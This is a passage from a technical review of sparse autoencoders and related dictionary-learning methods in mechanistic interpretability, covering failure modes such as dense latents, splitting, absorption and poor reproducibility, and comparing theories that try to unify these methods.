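The constant offset can also keep a latent on for every input. In the example above, a latent with a weight of +0.01 on the large dimension always gets +10. Simon and colleagues found that before training, large offsets made most latents either always on or always off, so few responded to the input.

Dense latents are those that activate on a large share of tokens. Delisle and Tan cite Sun and colleagues (2025), who found pairs of dense latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The latents in each pair had opposing directions along the axis of greatest variance, so together they could represent both positive and negative positions on that axis. A single latent can't do this because its activation is never negative.

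Dense latents also appear when the SAE isn't sparse enough. Gao and colleagues saw many of them on GPT-2 with 512 active latents per token, where the activations have only 768 dimensions. Most of their quality measures also got worse at that point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) includes a ReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B that averages about 1,290 active latents per token out of roughly 16,000, so the average latent is active on about 8% of tokens.

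A dense latent may not always be a fault. A network may well carry some signals that are relevant to almost every token, and the sparsity assumption would be wrong for those signals. Engineers can penalise dense latents to make them rarer, but the SAE would then have to represent any dense signal in some other way.

### Splitting, and the first-letter test

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured such splitting using the first letter of a word, because the correct answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", then trained a linear probe to predict the letter from the activation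 at the word.

They then looked for the latents that best identify each letter. They scored classifiers with F1, which combines precision (how often the latent is right when it activates) with recall (the share of relevant tokens it activates on). They counted a letter as split if a probe using two latents scored more than 0.03 higher than a probe using the single best one. In one SAE, the letter L split into a latent for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

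A split like this does little harm, since both latents are easy to find and the distinction between them is real, but someone who wants all words that start with L has to use both. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, still uses the test's 0.03 threshold. It also requires a latent to have an F1 above 0.4 to count as representing a first letter.

### Absorption leaves holes in a concept

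While running this test, Chanin and colleagues noticed a more serious failure. One Gemma Scope SAE had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It activated on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe could detect its first letter. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

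They checked whether this other latent had taken over the spelling information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) But on "short" it was about five times as active as the main latent usually is, so it added about as much "starts with S" to the activation as the main latent usually does. Removing it reduced the model's preference for S far more than removing any other latent did. Removing it had no significant effect once they had taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

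Absorption therefore leaves the information in the reconstruction but makes the general latent unreliable. Someone who reads the latent's top examples sees only words that start with S, and can't tell that it fails to fire on some other S-words. This would be a serious problem for a latent used to monitor deception, because the cases it misses might be the ones that matter.

To estimate how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues collected words on which the probe found the right letter but no latent for that letter was active. They removed other latents one at a time and counted a case of absorption if one had a much larger effect than the rest and its direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe gets right. This rate is probably too low because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed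 information or the main latent activates weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved the letter information to a later token.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more frequent in wider and sparser dictionaries. A small synthetic example was enough to reproduce it. An SAE with four latents perfectly recovered four features that occurred independently, but once one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature went silent whenever the specific one was present. (Theories of dictionary learning try to prove why the pressure for sparsity favours this outcome.)

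Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE reduces absorption without removing it, and more training data doesn't reliably reduce it. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens frequently had less absorption than SAEs trained on 500 million. SAEs on MLP sublayers may be an exception. Paulo and Belrose (2025) saw no absorption in them in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, although they caution that the test was designed mostly for the residual stream.

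### When several concepts share one latent

Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts that a smaller dictionary keeps apart. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with three latents for colours and three for shapes needs two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, needs only a single active latent, so its representation is sparser even though "blue square" isn't a basic concept.

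They looked for such combinations in an SAE with 49,152 latents on GPT-2. They trained a second, much smaller SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents instead of on activations. The meta-SAE used about four of its 2,304 latents to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the latent for Albert Einstein as a sum of latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the meta-SAE latents that made up one of the original latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

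The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so much of the average latent isn't a combination of these units. The directions for "Einstein" and "scientist" would probably overlap even if the network used "Einstein" as a basic unit, because the two concepts have similar effects on what the network predicts next. The experiment shows that some latents in larger dictionaries can be divided further, but not that the network uses the smaller units.

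Setting L0, the number of active latents, too low also rewards this kind of merging, even when colour and shape are unrelated. If an SAE could use only one latent per input, the nine combined latents would lose nothing, but the six-latent dictionary would have to drop either the colour or the shape every time. That would lose half of the squared length if the two directions were perpendicular and equally strong.

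Researchers must choose L0 without knowing how many features are present, and real SAEs are sensitive to the choice. In Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found that a low L0 tended to give first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, while a high L0 tended to do the reverse. Average scores were best at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the network and 50–100 in the second half. They warn against treating these values as optimal, because the results differ between letters.

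The best L0 is different on other tests. Gao and colleagues found that as L0 rose, explanations based on token patterns became less accurate, but the latents became better, up to a point, at picking out concepts the researchers had listed in advance. A low L0 also increases absorption, and a high L0 makes latents in TopK SAEs less reproducible. No value avoids all of these problems, and reconstruction error doesn't help in choosing one because it always falls when more latents may be active.

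### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues also tested whether larger dictionaries only refine smaller ones, by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that carries information the smaller SAE lacks improves the reconstruction, but one that resembles a latent already in the smaller SAE makes the reconstruction worse, because the same information is counted twice.

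In sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on GPT-2, adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one tended to improve the smaller SAE if the latent's cosine similarity with all of the smaller SAE's latents was below 0.7. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary had no counterpart in the dictionary half its size. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error differed less, at 2.52 and 2.23.

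The other latents in the larger dictionary covered information the smaller one already had, usually with finer distinctions. Some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain latents that aren't basic, so no size gives a complete list of basic units. They recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever works best for the task.

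They studied two fairly small language models. They also chose the cut-off of 0.7 by looking at the data, and used 0.4 for Gemma. A different cut-off would change how many latents count as new, but probably not the finding that both kinds exist.

### Do two training runs find the same latents?

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same data, in the same order, but with different random initial weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, which is loose for directions that are supposed to be the same, although two random directions in a space this large would be almost perpendicular.

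Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in just one of them. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to describe, though they had lower interpretability scores on average than the shared ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to fragments inside longer words. So a single SAE misses interpretable latents that another run would find, and a good description of a latent doesn't guarantee that it will recur in another run.

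Gerasimov and colleagues measured this more finely by training 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similar decoder direction. The average latent recurred in about 75% of runs. This is a more encouraging figure than 42%, but it comes from a smaller dictionary and a different model, and the test ignores the encoder. Most latents recurred either almost always or almost never, and the proportions depended on the type of SAE:

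| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
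| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of $k$, and JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold below which it stays off. The older ReLU design is by far the most reproducible but reconstructs activations worst. JumpReLU looks like the best compromise here. With 93 active latents, it explains as much variance as TopK does with 80, and it has a third as many unstable latents. In the main TopK setting, more training at first reduced the share of latents that almost never recur, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

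The unstable latents matter less to the network, at least individually. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable latents and groups of unstable latents four times as large, to compensate for unstable latents activating less often. Removing the stable ones did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Substrings (fragments of words) also appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents, against 11% for stable latents.

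However, the unstable latents in one SAE together spanned a subspace that closely matched the one spanned by those in another. This suggests that different runs learn different directions within the same subspace, as they could for the weekday circle. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic features confined to a plane, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real SAE has the same cause.

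They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The stable latents largely disappeared, but automatic descriptions could still score highly. Reproducibility is therefore a useful check in addition to description scores. Reproducible latents can still be wrong, though, because a systematic error such as absorption could recur in every run.

A partial remedy is to train several SAEs, pool their latents, remove near-duplicates and build a new dictionary from the latents that recur most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained almost as much variance as ordinary SAEs. The method requires several training runs instead of one, and some latents became less reproducible again during the further training.

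### How much data does a dictionary need?

Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million, using three language models. On most standard measures, the SAEs trained on far less data came close to the reference. Their reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens and almost matched the reference with 25 million. With more data, scores for automatic descriptions rose for some SAEs and fell for others.

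The latents took much longer to stabilize. One SAE on Gemma 2 2B used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number for each token. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, only 2% of its latents matched the reference with 5 million training tokens. This rose to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the figures were 28%, 41% and 47%. Two SAEs can therefore produce nearly the same reconstructions even when most of their latents differ.

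A looser test gave higher numbers. Even at 5 million tokens, 67% of the BatchTopK latents had the same partner in the reference by both encoder and decoder direction. But a latent and its partner can respond to different things. In one ReLU SAE, a latent for medical terms had a partner for mathematical expressions and code.

Two of the three example pairs that the paper prints have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, runs with different seeds would probably agree even less. Ghosh and colleagues also write that they held the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation once, in batches of 2,048. These two claims seem incompatible, because 5 million activations fill only about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. Some of the gap may therefore come from shorter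 training rather than less data.

The choice of data matters as well as the amount. Ghosh and colleagues compared training on random samples with training on samples chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The second method favoured activations with large norms. The diverse samples gave latents with better automatic descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but random samples gave better reconstructions. An SAE's high description score may therefore come partly from training on unusual activations.

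### A few extreme activation values

Many language models produce extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first token. These values, called massive activations, seem to serve as anchors for attention heads. Unlike the constant offsets that cause dead latents, they appear only on some tokens. GPT-2 has few dead latents but is badly affected by massive activations.

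Delisle and Tan found that, in the middle layers of ten language models, massive activations put 70–99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. This makes the share of variance explained a misleading score, because an SAE that reconstructs only that direction can score as high as 99.9%. Their SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in all other directions.

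Massive activations also distort rankings of which latents matter. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Researchers often use such rankings to choose which latents to study, so they could easily end up studying ones that depend on the random seed.

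The SAE rebuilds the dominant direction from a few dozen latents that each point partly along it and partly elsewhere, and the parts that point elsewhere cancel out. These latents appear important because removing one upsets the cancellation. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the component of each top latent outside the dominant direction, and this alone caused 88–100% of the damage.

This appears to conflict with the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that stable latents in GPT-2 matter more. But they compared random groups, while Delisle and Tan looked at the very top of a ranking. Across the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility.

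Delisle and Tan fix the problem by removing the dominant direction from the activations, training the SAE on the rest, and adding the direction back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recur in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The new SAEs also did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions at the same sparsity. Error outside the dominant direction fell by 34% in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

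Some simpler changes partly fix these problems. On GPT-2, adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE raised the recurrence of the top 50 latents from 6% to 95% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%. Leaving out the first token lowered the dominant direction's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen the share stayed at 99.7%.

The dictionary as a whole is still not reproducible. After Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction, the most important latents recurred, but only 44–68% of all latents did.

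## Can one formula cover all the methods?

SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders can all develop latents that respond to unrelated concepts, latents that never activate, and latents for a general concept that fail to activate on some instances of it. Engineers can remedy some of these failures, for example with resampling or auxiliary losses, but they found most of the remedies by trial and error. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang and colleagues argue that the failures are so alike, and so persistent even on clean data, that the cause probably lies in the training problem itself. Earlier theory covered only SAEs with tied weights, where the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. If all the methods solve the same mathematical problem, researchers can prove a result once and apply it to every method.

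One can reply that useful work is possible before there is a unified theory. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) reduced absorption by training several nested dictionaries at once, without relying on a theorem. They suggest that other problems with SAEs may also be easier to solve than people thought. Simon and colleagues likewise revived most of the dead latents on protein models by measuring the average activation and subtracting it.

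Both groups could measure the failure they wanted to fix. Researchers can count dead latents, and the first-letter test detects absorption for at least one kind of concept. But they can't count how many of a real SAE's latents match the network's own features, because there is no list of those features. Trial and error is much less useful for that problem, so a proof would help most there, provided its assumptions resemble real training.

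### The general formula

In the formula that Tang and colleagues propose, an encoder matrix $W_E$ reads an activation $x_p$, an activation rule $\sigma$ turns the result into latents, and a decoder matrix $W_D$ uses the latents to predict a target $x_r$. Training minimises the squared error, averaged over inputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert x_r - W_D\,\sigma(W_E x_p)\rVert_2^2\,\big]$$

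The methods differ in what they read and what they predict:

| Method | What it reads ($x_p$) | What it predicts ($x_r$) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | the activation at one place | the same activation |
| Transcoder | the input of an MLP sublayer | the output of that sublayer |
| Crosscoder across layers | the activations of several layers, joined into one long vector | the same long vector |
| Crosscoder across models | the activations of two models on the same token, joined | the same joined vector |
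| Causal crosscoder | activations at earlier layers | activations at later layers |

Joining the layers works because the squared length of a long vector is the sum of the squared lengths of its pieces, so the total error is the sum of the errors at each layer. The causal crosscoder, which *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes as a generalisation of the transcoder, fits just as easily. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives equations for the two-model crosscoder, which has an encoder for each model and averages their outputs. Averaging them is equivalent to using one encoder matrix made of the two encoders side by side, each multiplied by one half.

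The activation rules have something in common too. Call the numbers $z = W_E x_p$ the pre-activations, and suppose four latents have pre-activations 3, 1, 0.4 and −2:

| Rule | A latent stays on if its pre-activation is | Latents for 3, 1, 0.4, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | positive | 3, 1, 0.4, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | above the latent's own threshold | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | among the $k$ largest for this input | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
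| BatchTopK, average of 1 | among the largest in the whole batch | 3, 1, 0, 0 if the batch has one other input, with nothing above 1 |

Each latent is either zero or exactly its pre-activation:

$$\sigma(z)_i \in \{0,\ z_i\}$$

These rules switch latents off but never rescale them. As long as the same latents stay on, the output is a linear function of the input, and the theorems that Tang and colleagues prove about the minima of this loss depend on it. The rules are even more alike than the table suggests. After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace BatchTopK's batch selection with a fixed threshold, which turns it into JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents.

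### What the squared error leaves out

A ReLU SAE that minimised only the squared error would not need to be sparse. It could have twice as many latents as the activation has dimensions, with one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and one for the negative part. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a) = a$, the decoder could then rebuild every activation perfectly, giving zero loss, even though the latents only split the original coordinates by sign.

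The L1 penalty raises the loss of such solutions. Tang and colleagues include it when they write out the loss of a ReLU SAE, but their theorems cover only the squared error. The theorems also leave out the L0 penalty that JumpReLU SAEs rely on. They suit TopK and BatchTopK SAEs much better, because the activation rule itself limits the number of active latents. Even for TopK, though, Tang and colleagues misstate the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues. They describe it as training spare latents to reconstruct the whole activation, but the original trains dead latents to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave.

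They also omit the biases (the learned offsets) to simplify the mathematics. Suppose two features overlap by 0.1 and only feature 2 is active, with strength 1. A latent aligned with feature 1 then has a pre-activation of 0.1. A bias of −0.1 would reduce this to zero, but without a bias, a ReLU latent activates on every feature that overlaps positively with its direction.

We can restore the encoder biases with a standard trick, adding a coordinate to $x_p$ that always equals 1 so that its weight acts as a bias. But the theorems assume that every feature is absent from most inputs, and a constant coordinate would need a feature that is always present. Activations with a large constant offset break the same assumption. Simon and colleagues traced dead latents to such offsets, so although the theory is meant to explain dead latents, in its present form it can't describe one of their best-documented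 causes.

Transcoders pose a further difficulty, because the theorems assume that the input and the target are combinations of the same features, and that every feature has a direction of length 1 in the input. An MLP sublayer that computes something new, such as a "blue square" signal from "blue" and "square", doesn't satisfy this. Treating "blue but not square", "square but not blue" and "blue square" as three separate features of the input would make the assumption hold, but the supposed ground truth would then consist of the merged concepts that Leask and colleagues regard as a fault in large dictionaries.

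### Gated SAEs, skip connections and cross-layer transcoders

A gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent, one to determine whether the latent is on and another to set its strength. Tang and colleagues mention it only briefly, as ReLU with an added gate. In the usual design, both numbers come from the same encoder direction $w$. The strength is $s\,(w \cdot x) + b$, with $s$ positive, and the gate opens when $w \cdot x + c > 0$, which is equivalent to the strength being above $b - sc$. A gated SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE with that threshold (or with a threshold of zero, if $b - sc$ is negative), so it fits the formula. But the theorems omit the biases $b$ and $c$, which makes the threshold zero and reduces the gated SAE to an ordinary ReLU SAE.

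Some transcoders have a skip connection, a matrix $W_S$ that carries the input straight to the output:

$$\hat{x}_r = W_D\,\sigma(W_E x_p) + W_S x_p$$

The sparse latents then only have to account for what a linear map can't, whereas in the general formula everything passes through the latents. If $W_S$ were fixed, we could make $x_r - W_S x_p$ the target. But $W_S$ trains along with the other matrices, so the target keeps changing. Tang and colleagues don't extend the theory to this case, though it looks easy to do.

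Cross-layer transcoders are harder to fit into the formula. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. We can still join the layers into long vectors, but many entries of $W_E$ and $W_D$ must be zero, because a latent at layer 5 can't read layer 9 or write to layer 2. A good solution to the unrestricted problem may violate this constraint. For instance, Tang and colleagues construct a solution that recovers the true features, but its encoder reads a feature everywhere it appears, which a cross-layer transcoder can't do if the feature appears in several layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes allocating sparsity dynamically across the layers of transcoders, which changes the activation rule but not the required zeros.

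Some methods add terms to the loss that no choice of $x_p$, $x_r$ and $\sigma$ can produce. *Interactions between crosscoder features* penalises crosscoder latents for acting on the same MLP neuron at the same time, and the penalty contains the weights of the network under study. In one layer of a small story-writing model, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron preserved 63% of performance for the crosscoder trained with the penalty and 10% for the one trained without it. A theory of reconstruction error alone cannot explain why the two crosscoders differ.

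Even ordinary crosscoders, which fit the formula well, have a failure that it can't express. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight layers of four language models. The lengths of the decoder directions suggested that a typical latent was spread over more than seven layers. But when they set the input from one layer at a time to zero, the average latent effectively depended on only about two. The formula can't describe a latent as depending on too few layers because it joins the layers into a single vector and doesn't record which numbers came from which layer.

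To fix this, they make the layers share a common set of weight patterns, and during training they blank out random layers of the input while still requiring all layers in the output. The combination cut the reconstruction error by 25–50% and roughly doubled the number of layers that a latent depends on. Blanking out layers fits the general formula, with the incomplete activations as $x_p$ and the complete ones as $x_r$. The formula can therefore describe part of the fix, but someone who looked only at the formula would have no reason to suspect that the problem exists.

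### Two meanings of "Matryoshka"

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are the method that Tang and colleagues describe least accurately. They write the loss as a sum over several values of $k$:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert x_r - W_D\,\mathrm{TopK}_{k_i}(W_E x_p)\rVert_2^2\,\big]$$

Bussmann and colleagues instead sum over several dictionary sizes $m$. Leaving out the bias and the auxiliary loss, their version is

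$$\sum_{m}\, \lVert x - W_D^{(1:m)}\, z_{1:m}\rVert_2^2$$

where $z_{1:m}$ contains the first $m$ latents and $W_D^{(1:m)}$ their directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) defines the method in the same way. In the sum over $k$, any latent can be among the strongest for some input. With nested dictionaries the first latents have a special role, because they must reconstruct every input without help from the later ones, and this pushes them towards general concepts.

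The difference decides whether the loss discourages absorption. Let the direction for "starts with S" and the direction for the word "short" be perpendicular and of length 1, so that the activation on "short" is their sum. A healthy dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both are active on "short". In an absorbing dictionary the general latent is silent on this word, and the latent for "short" has the sum as its direction. These are the squared errors on "short":

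| Part of the loss | Healthy dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest latent only ($k = 1$) | 1 | 0 |
| Two strongest latents ($k = 2$) | 0 | 0 |
| Small dictionary with only the general latent | 1 | 2 |
| Full dictionary | 0 | 0 |

In this example, summing over values of $k$ rewards absorption, while summing over nested dictionaries penalises it. The formula from Tang and colleagues actually describes methods like HierarchicalTopK.

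Experiments agree with the calculation for nested dictionaries. On synthetic data modelled on Chanin and colleagues', Bussmann and colleagues found absorption in a standard SAE but not in a Matryoshka SAE. In a model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent fired on the name instead. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than standard ones and were better at detecting known concepts, but their reconstruction was slightly worse.

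We can fix the mistake by setting the later decoder columns to zero, which makes each nested dictionary fit the general formula. But someone would have to redo the results about minima for the corrected sum. The correction matters because absorption is one of the main things the theory is meant to explain. Bussmann and colleagues attribute absorption to the standard loss itself. If they are right, even an optimiser that always found the best solution would produce it.

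### Activation rules as projections

The general formula emphasises what ReLU and TopK share. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) starts from much the same set of methods and focuses on their differences. It treats an activation rule as a projection, which replaces the list of pre-activations with the nearest point in some allowed set. For ReLU, the allowed set contains all lists without negative numbers. TopK adds the limit that at most $k$ numbers can be positive. JumpReLU isn't a single projection, but the paper builds it from ReLU and a second projection that sets each latent to 0 or 1.

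An SAE can use only the latents that its encoder and projection produce, which is why the SAE for the triangle halved the strengths of two active features. Classical sparse coding, which *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tries to unify with SAEs, instead searches for the best latents separately for each input.

Each rule therefore suits a particular arrangement of concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. Whether a TopK latent is active also depends on the values of the other latents, so the region where it is active has a more flexible shape, but TopK works best if concepts differ in angle and all require the same number of latents.

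Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points that each stood for a concept. In two dimensions, a straight line could easily separate a cluster far from the origin, but not one near it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified the far cluster perfectly (an F1 of 1) but never scored above 0.5 on the near one. In another test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 of 128 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. They didn't test BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs and might do better here.

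Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE for concepts like these, called SpaDE. It measures the distance from the activation to each of a set of learned reference points and projects the results onto lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. It scored an F1 of 1 on both the near and the far cluster. On activations from an image model, its latents were also the most specific to single image classes. However, the synthetic clusters suit a method based on distance, and the concepts were mutually exclusive in all the experiments. They argue that no SAE, SpaDE included, is best in general unless its design takes account of how the model in question arranges its concepts.

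SpaDE doesn't fit the general formula because its active latents don't equal their pre-activations. For example, its projection turns pre-activations of 1, 0.5 and −1 into latents of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Its reconstructions also have a different shape. Bhalla and colleagues contrast dictionaries that treat concepts as directions with dictionaries that treat them as points. Sums of directions can extend without limit, but mixtures of points stay inside the region that the points enclose. With one point for each weekday, that region is a seven-sided polygon inside the circle. Shifting weight from the Wednesday point to the Thursday point moves the reconstruction along an edge of the polygon, which approximates the change of day that a single-direction latent can't express. The error between the points is at most 1% of the squared length.

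The projection view includes the biases and sparsity penalties that the theorems of Tang and colleagues leave out. But Hindupur and colleagues develop it only for SAEs, and it doesn't establish whether training will find the right dictionary when the assumptions about geometry hold. Applying it also requires knowing how a model's concepts are arranged before anyone has extracted them, which researchers rarely know.

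### Counting bits instead of latents

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, question the goal of sparsity itself. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend as latents, together with the decoder that turns the latents back into activations, and count the bits in the whole message. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so for a large dataset the latents make up nearly all of the cost. Among SAEs with equally good reconstructions, the best is the one with the shortest message. This is the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor. If $L_0$ of $D$ latents are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, the latents for one input need at most about

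$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, because the sender has to say which latents are active as well as how strongly. A larger dictionary makes each active latent more expensive to name, so making $L_0$ smaller by adding latents eventually stops paying off.

For a public SAE on GPT-2, with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly would take 5,376. The opposite extreme is a useless dictionary with one entry for every possible input, for which Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits. They seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket, but their formula adds them, which gives about 2,006. The SAE's message is still the shortest, but its margin over the useless dictionary is much smaller. The comparison also doesn't penalize the SAE for losing 7% of the variance.

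One test of the idea used images of handwritten digits to compare SAEs of different sizes with the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. The latents of sparser SAEs looked like whole digits from the dataset, while those of denser SAEs looked like small fragments.

Description length also gives a rule for when to merge two concepts into one latent, which always lowers the average $L_0$. Suppose "blue" and "square" each occur on 10% of inputs, independently. Separate latents have an average $L_0$ of 0.20 and need 0.938 bits per input. Adding a latent for "blue square", and keeping the other two for inputs with only one of the concepts, lowers $L_0$ to 0.19 but increases the description length to 0.954 bits. If the concepts occur together on 8% of inputs instead of 1%, the merged version needs only 0.685 bits,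 so merging shortens the description. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* makes a similar point with the invented word "sidewalktree", which saves space when the two appear together but doesn't help describe a tree without a sidewalk.

Absorption is a harder case. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider "animal" and "bird", where every bird is an animal. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. If the sender encodes each latent separately, the two latents take 0.755 bits in total when "animal" stays on for birds, but only 0.573 when it is off for birds, so absorption gives the shorter message. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this by sending the "bird" latent only when "animal" is on, which reduces the total without absorption to 0.569 bits. This is always shorter than the absorbing version, but here the difference is under 1%, and the sender has to know in advance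 which concept contains which.

Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement called independent additivity, which a short message doesn't guarantee. People should be able to understand each latent separately and then combine the explanations, since nobody can keep track of every combination of thousands of latents. A decoder that adds up directions meets this condition mathematically. The condition is less helpful for latents that tile a circle of weekdays, because the relationship between them is part of what needs explaining. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest treating such groups as one feature with several dimensions.

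In principle, description length can compare any two dictionaries, whatever their activation rules. But Ayonrinde and colleagues use it to choose between SAEs after training, which means training many and discarding most. They leave adding it to the training loss for future work. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) comes closer to doing this, with a training loss whose three terms penalize the remaining error, the active latents and each dictionary entry that is used at all. Neither approach shows that the network itself uses the units that give the shortest description, since a compact code could divide the activations into different units from those that later layers use.

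## What do rival theories prove?

Researchers other than Tang and colleagues have also proved theorems about sparse dictionaries. Mathematicians were studying when a dictionary is unique long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, and several groups have recently tried to extend those results to SAEs. Most of these theories assume that activations are sums of a few true features, and address whether training will find them. One newer theory drops that assumption and describes the best possible dictionary for any data.

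### When is a dictionary unique?

Suppose we put many activations side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, and that

$$X = AS$$

The columns of $A$ are the true feature directions, and each column of $S$ lists the strengths of the features in one activation, most of them zero. We see only $X$. Without further conditions we can't recover $A$, because $AM^{-1}$ and $MS$ give the same data for any invertible matrix $M$. Researchers therefore choose a criterion, such as the fewest non-zero strengths, and look for a pair that is optimal under it. Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, call a dictionary identifiable if every optimal pair contains the true directions, up to their order and scale.

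For the criterion of fewest non-zero strengths, they credit the result to several papers, including one by Hillar and Sommer (2015). The result requires sparse activations, directions that differ enough from one another, and varied data. If each activation contains at most $s$ features, any $2s$ of the directions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Otherwise two different sets of $s$ features could produce the same activation.

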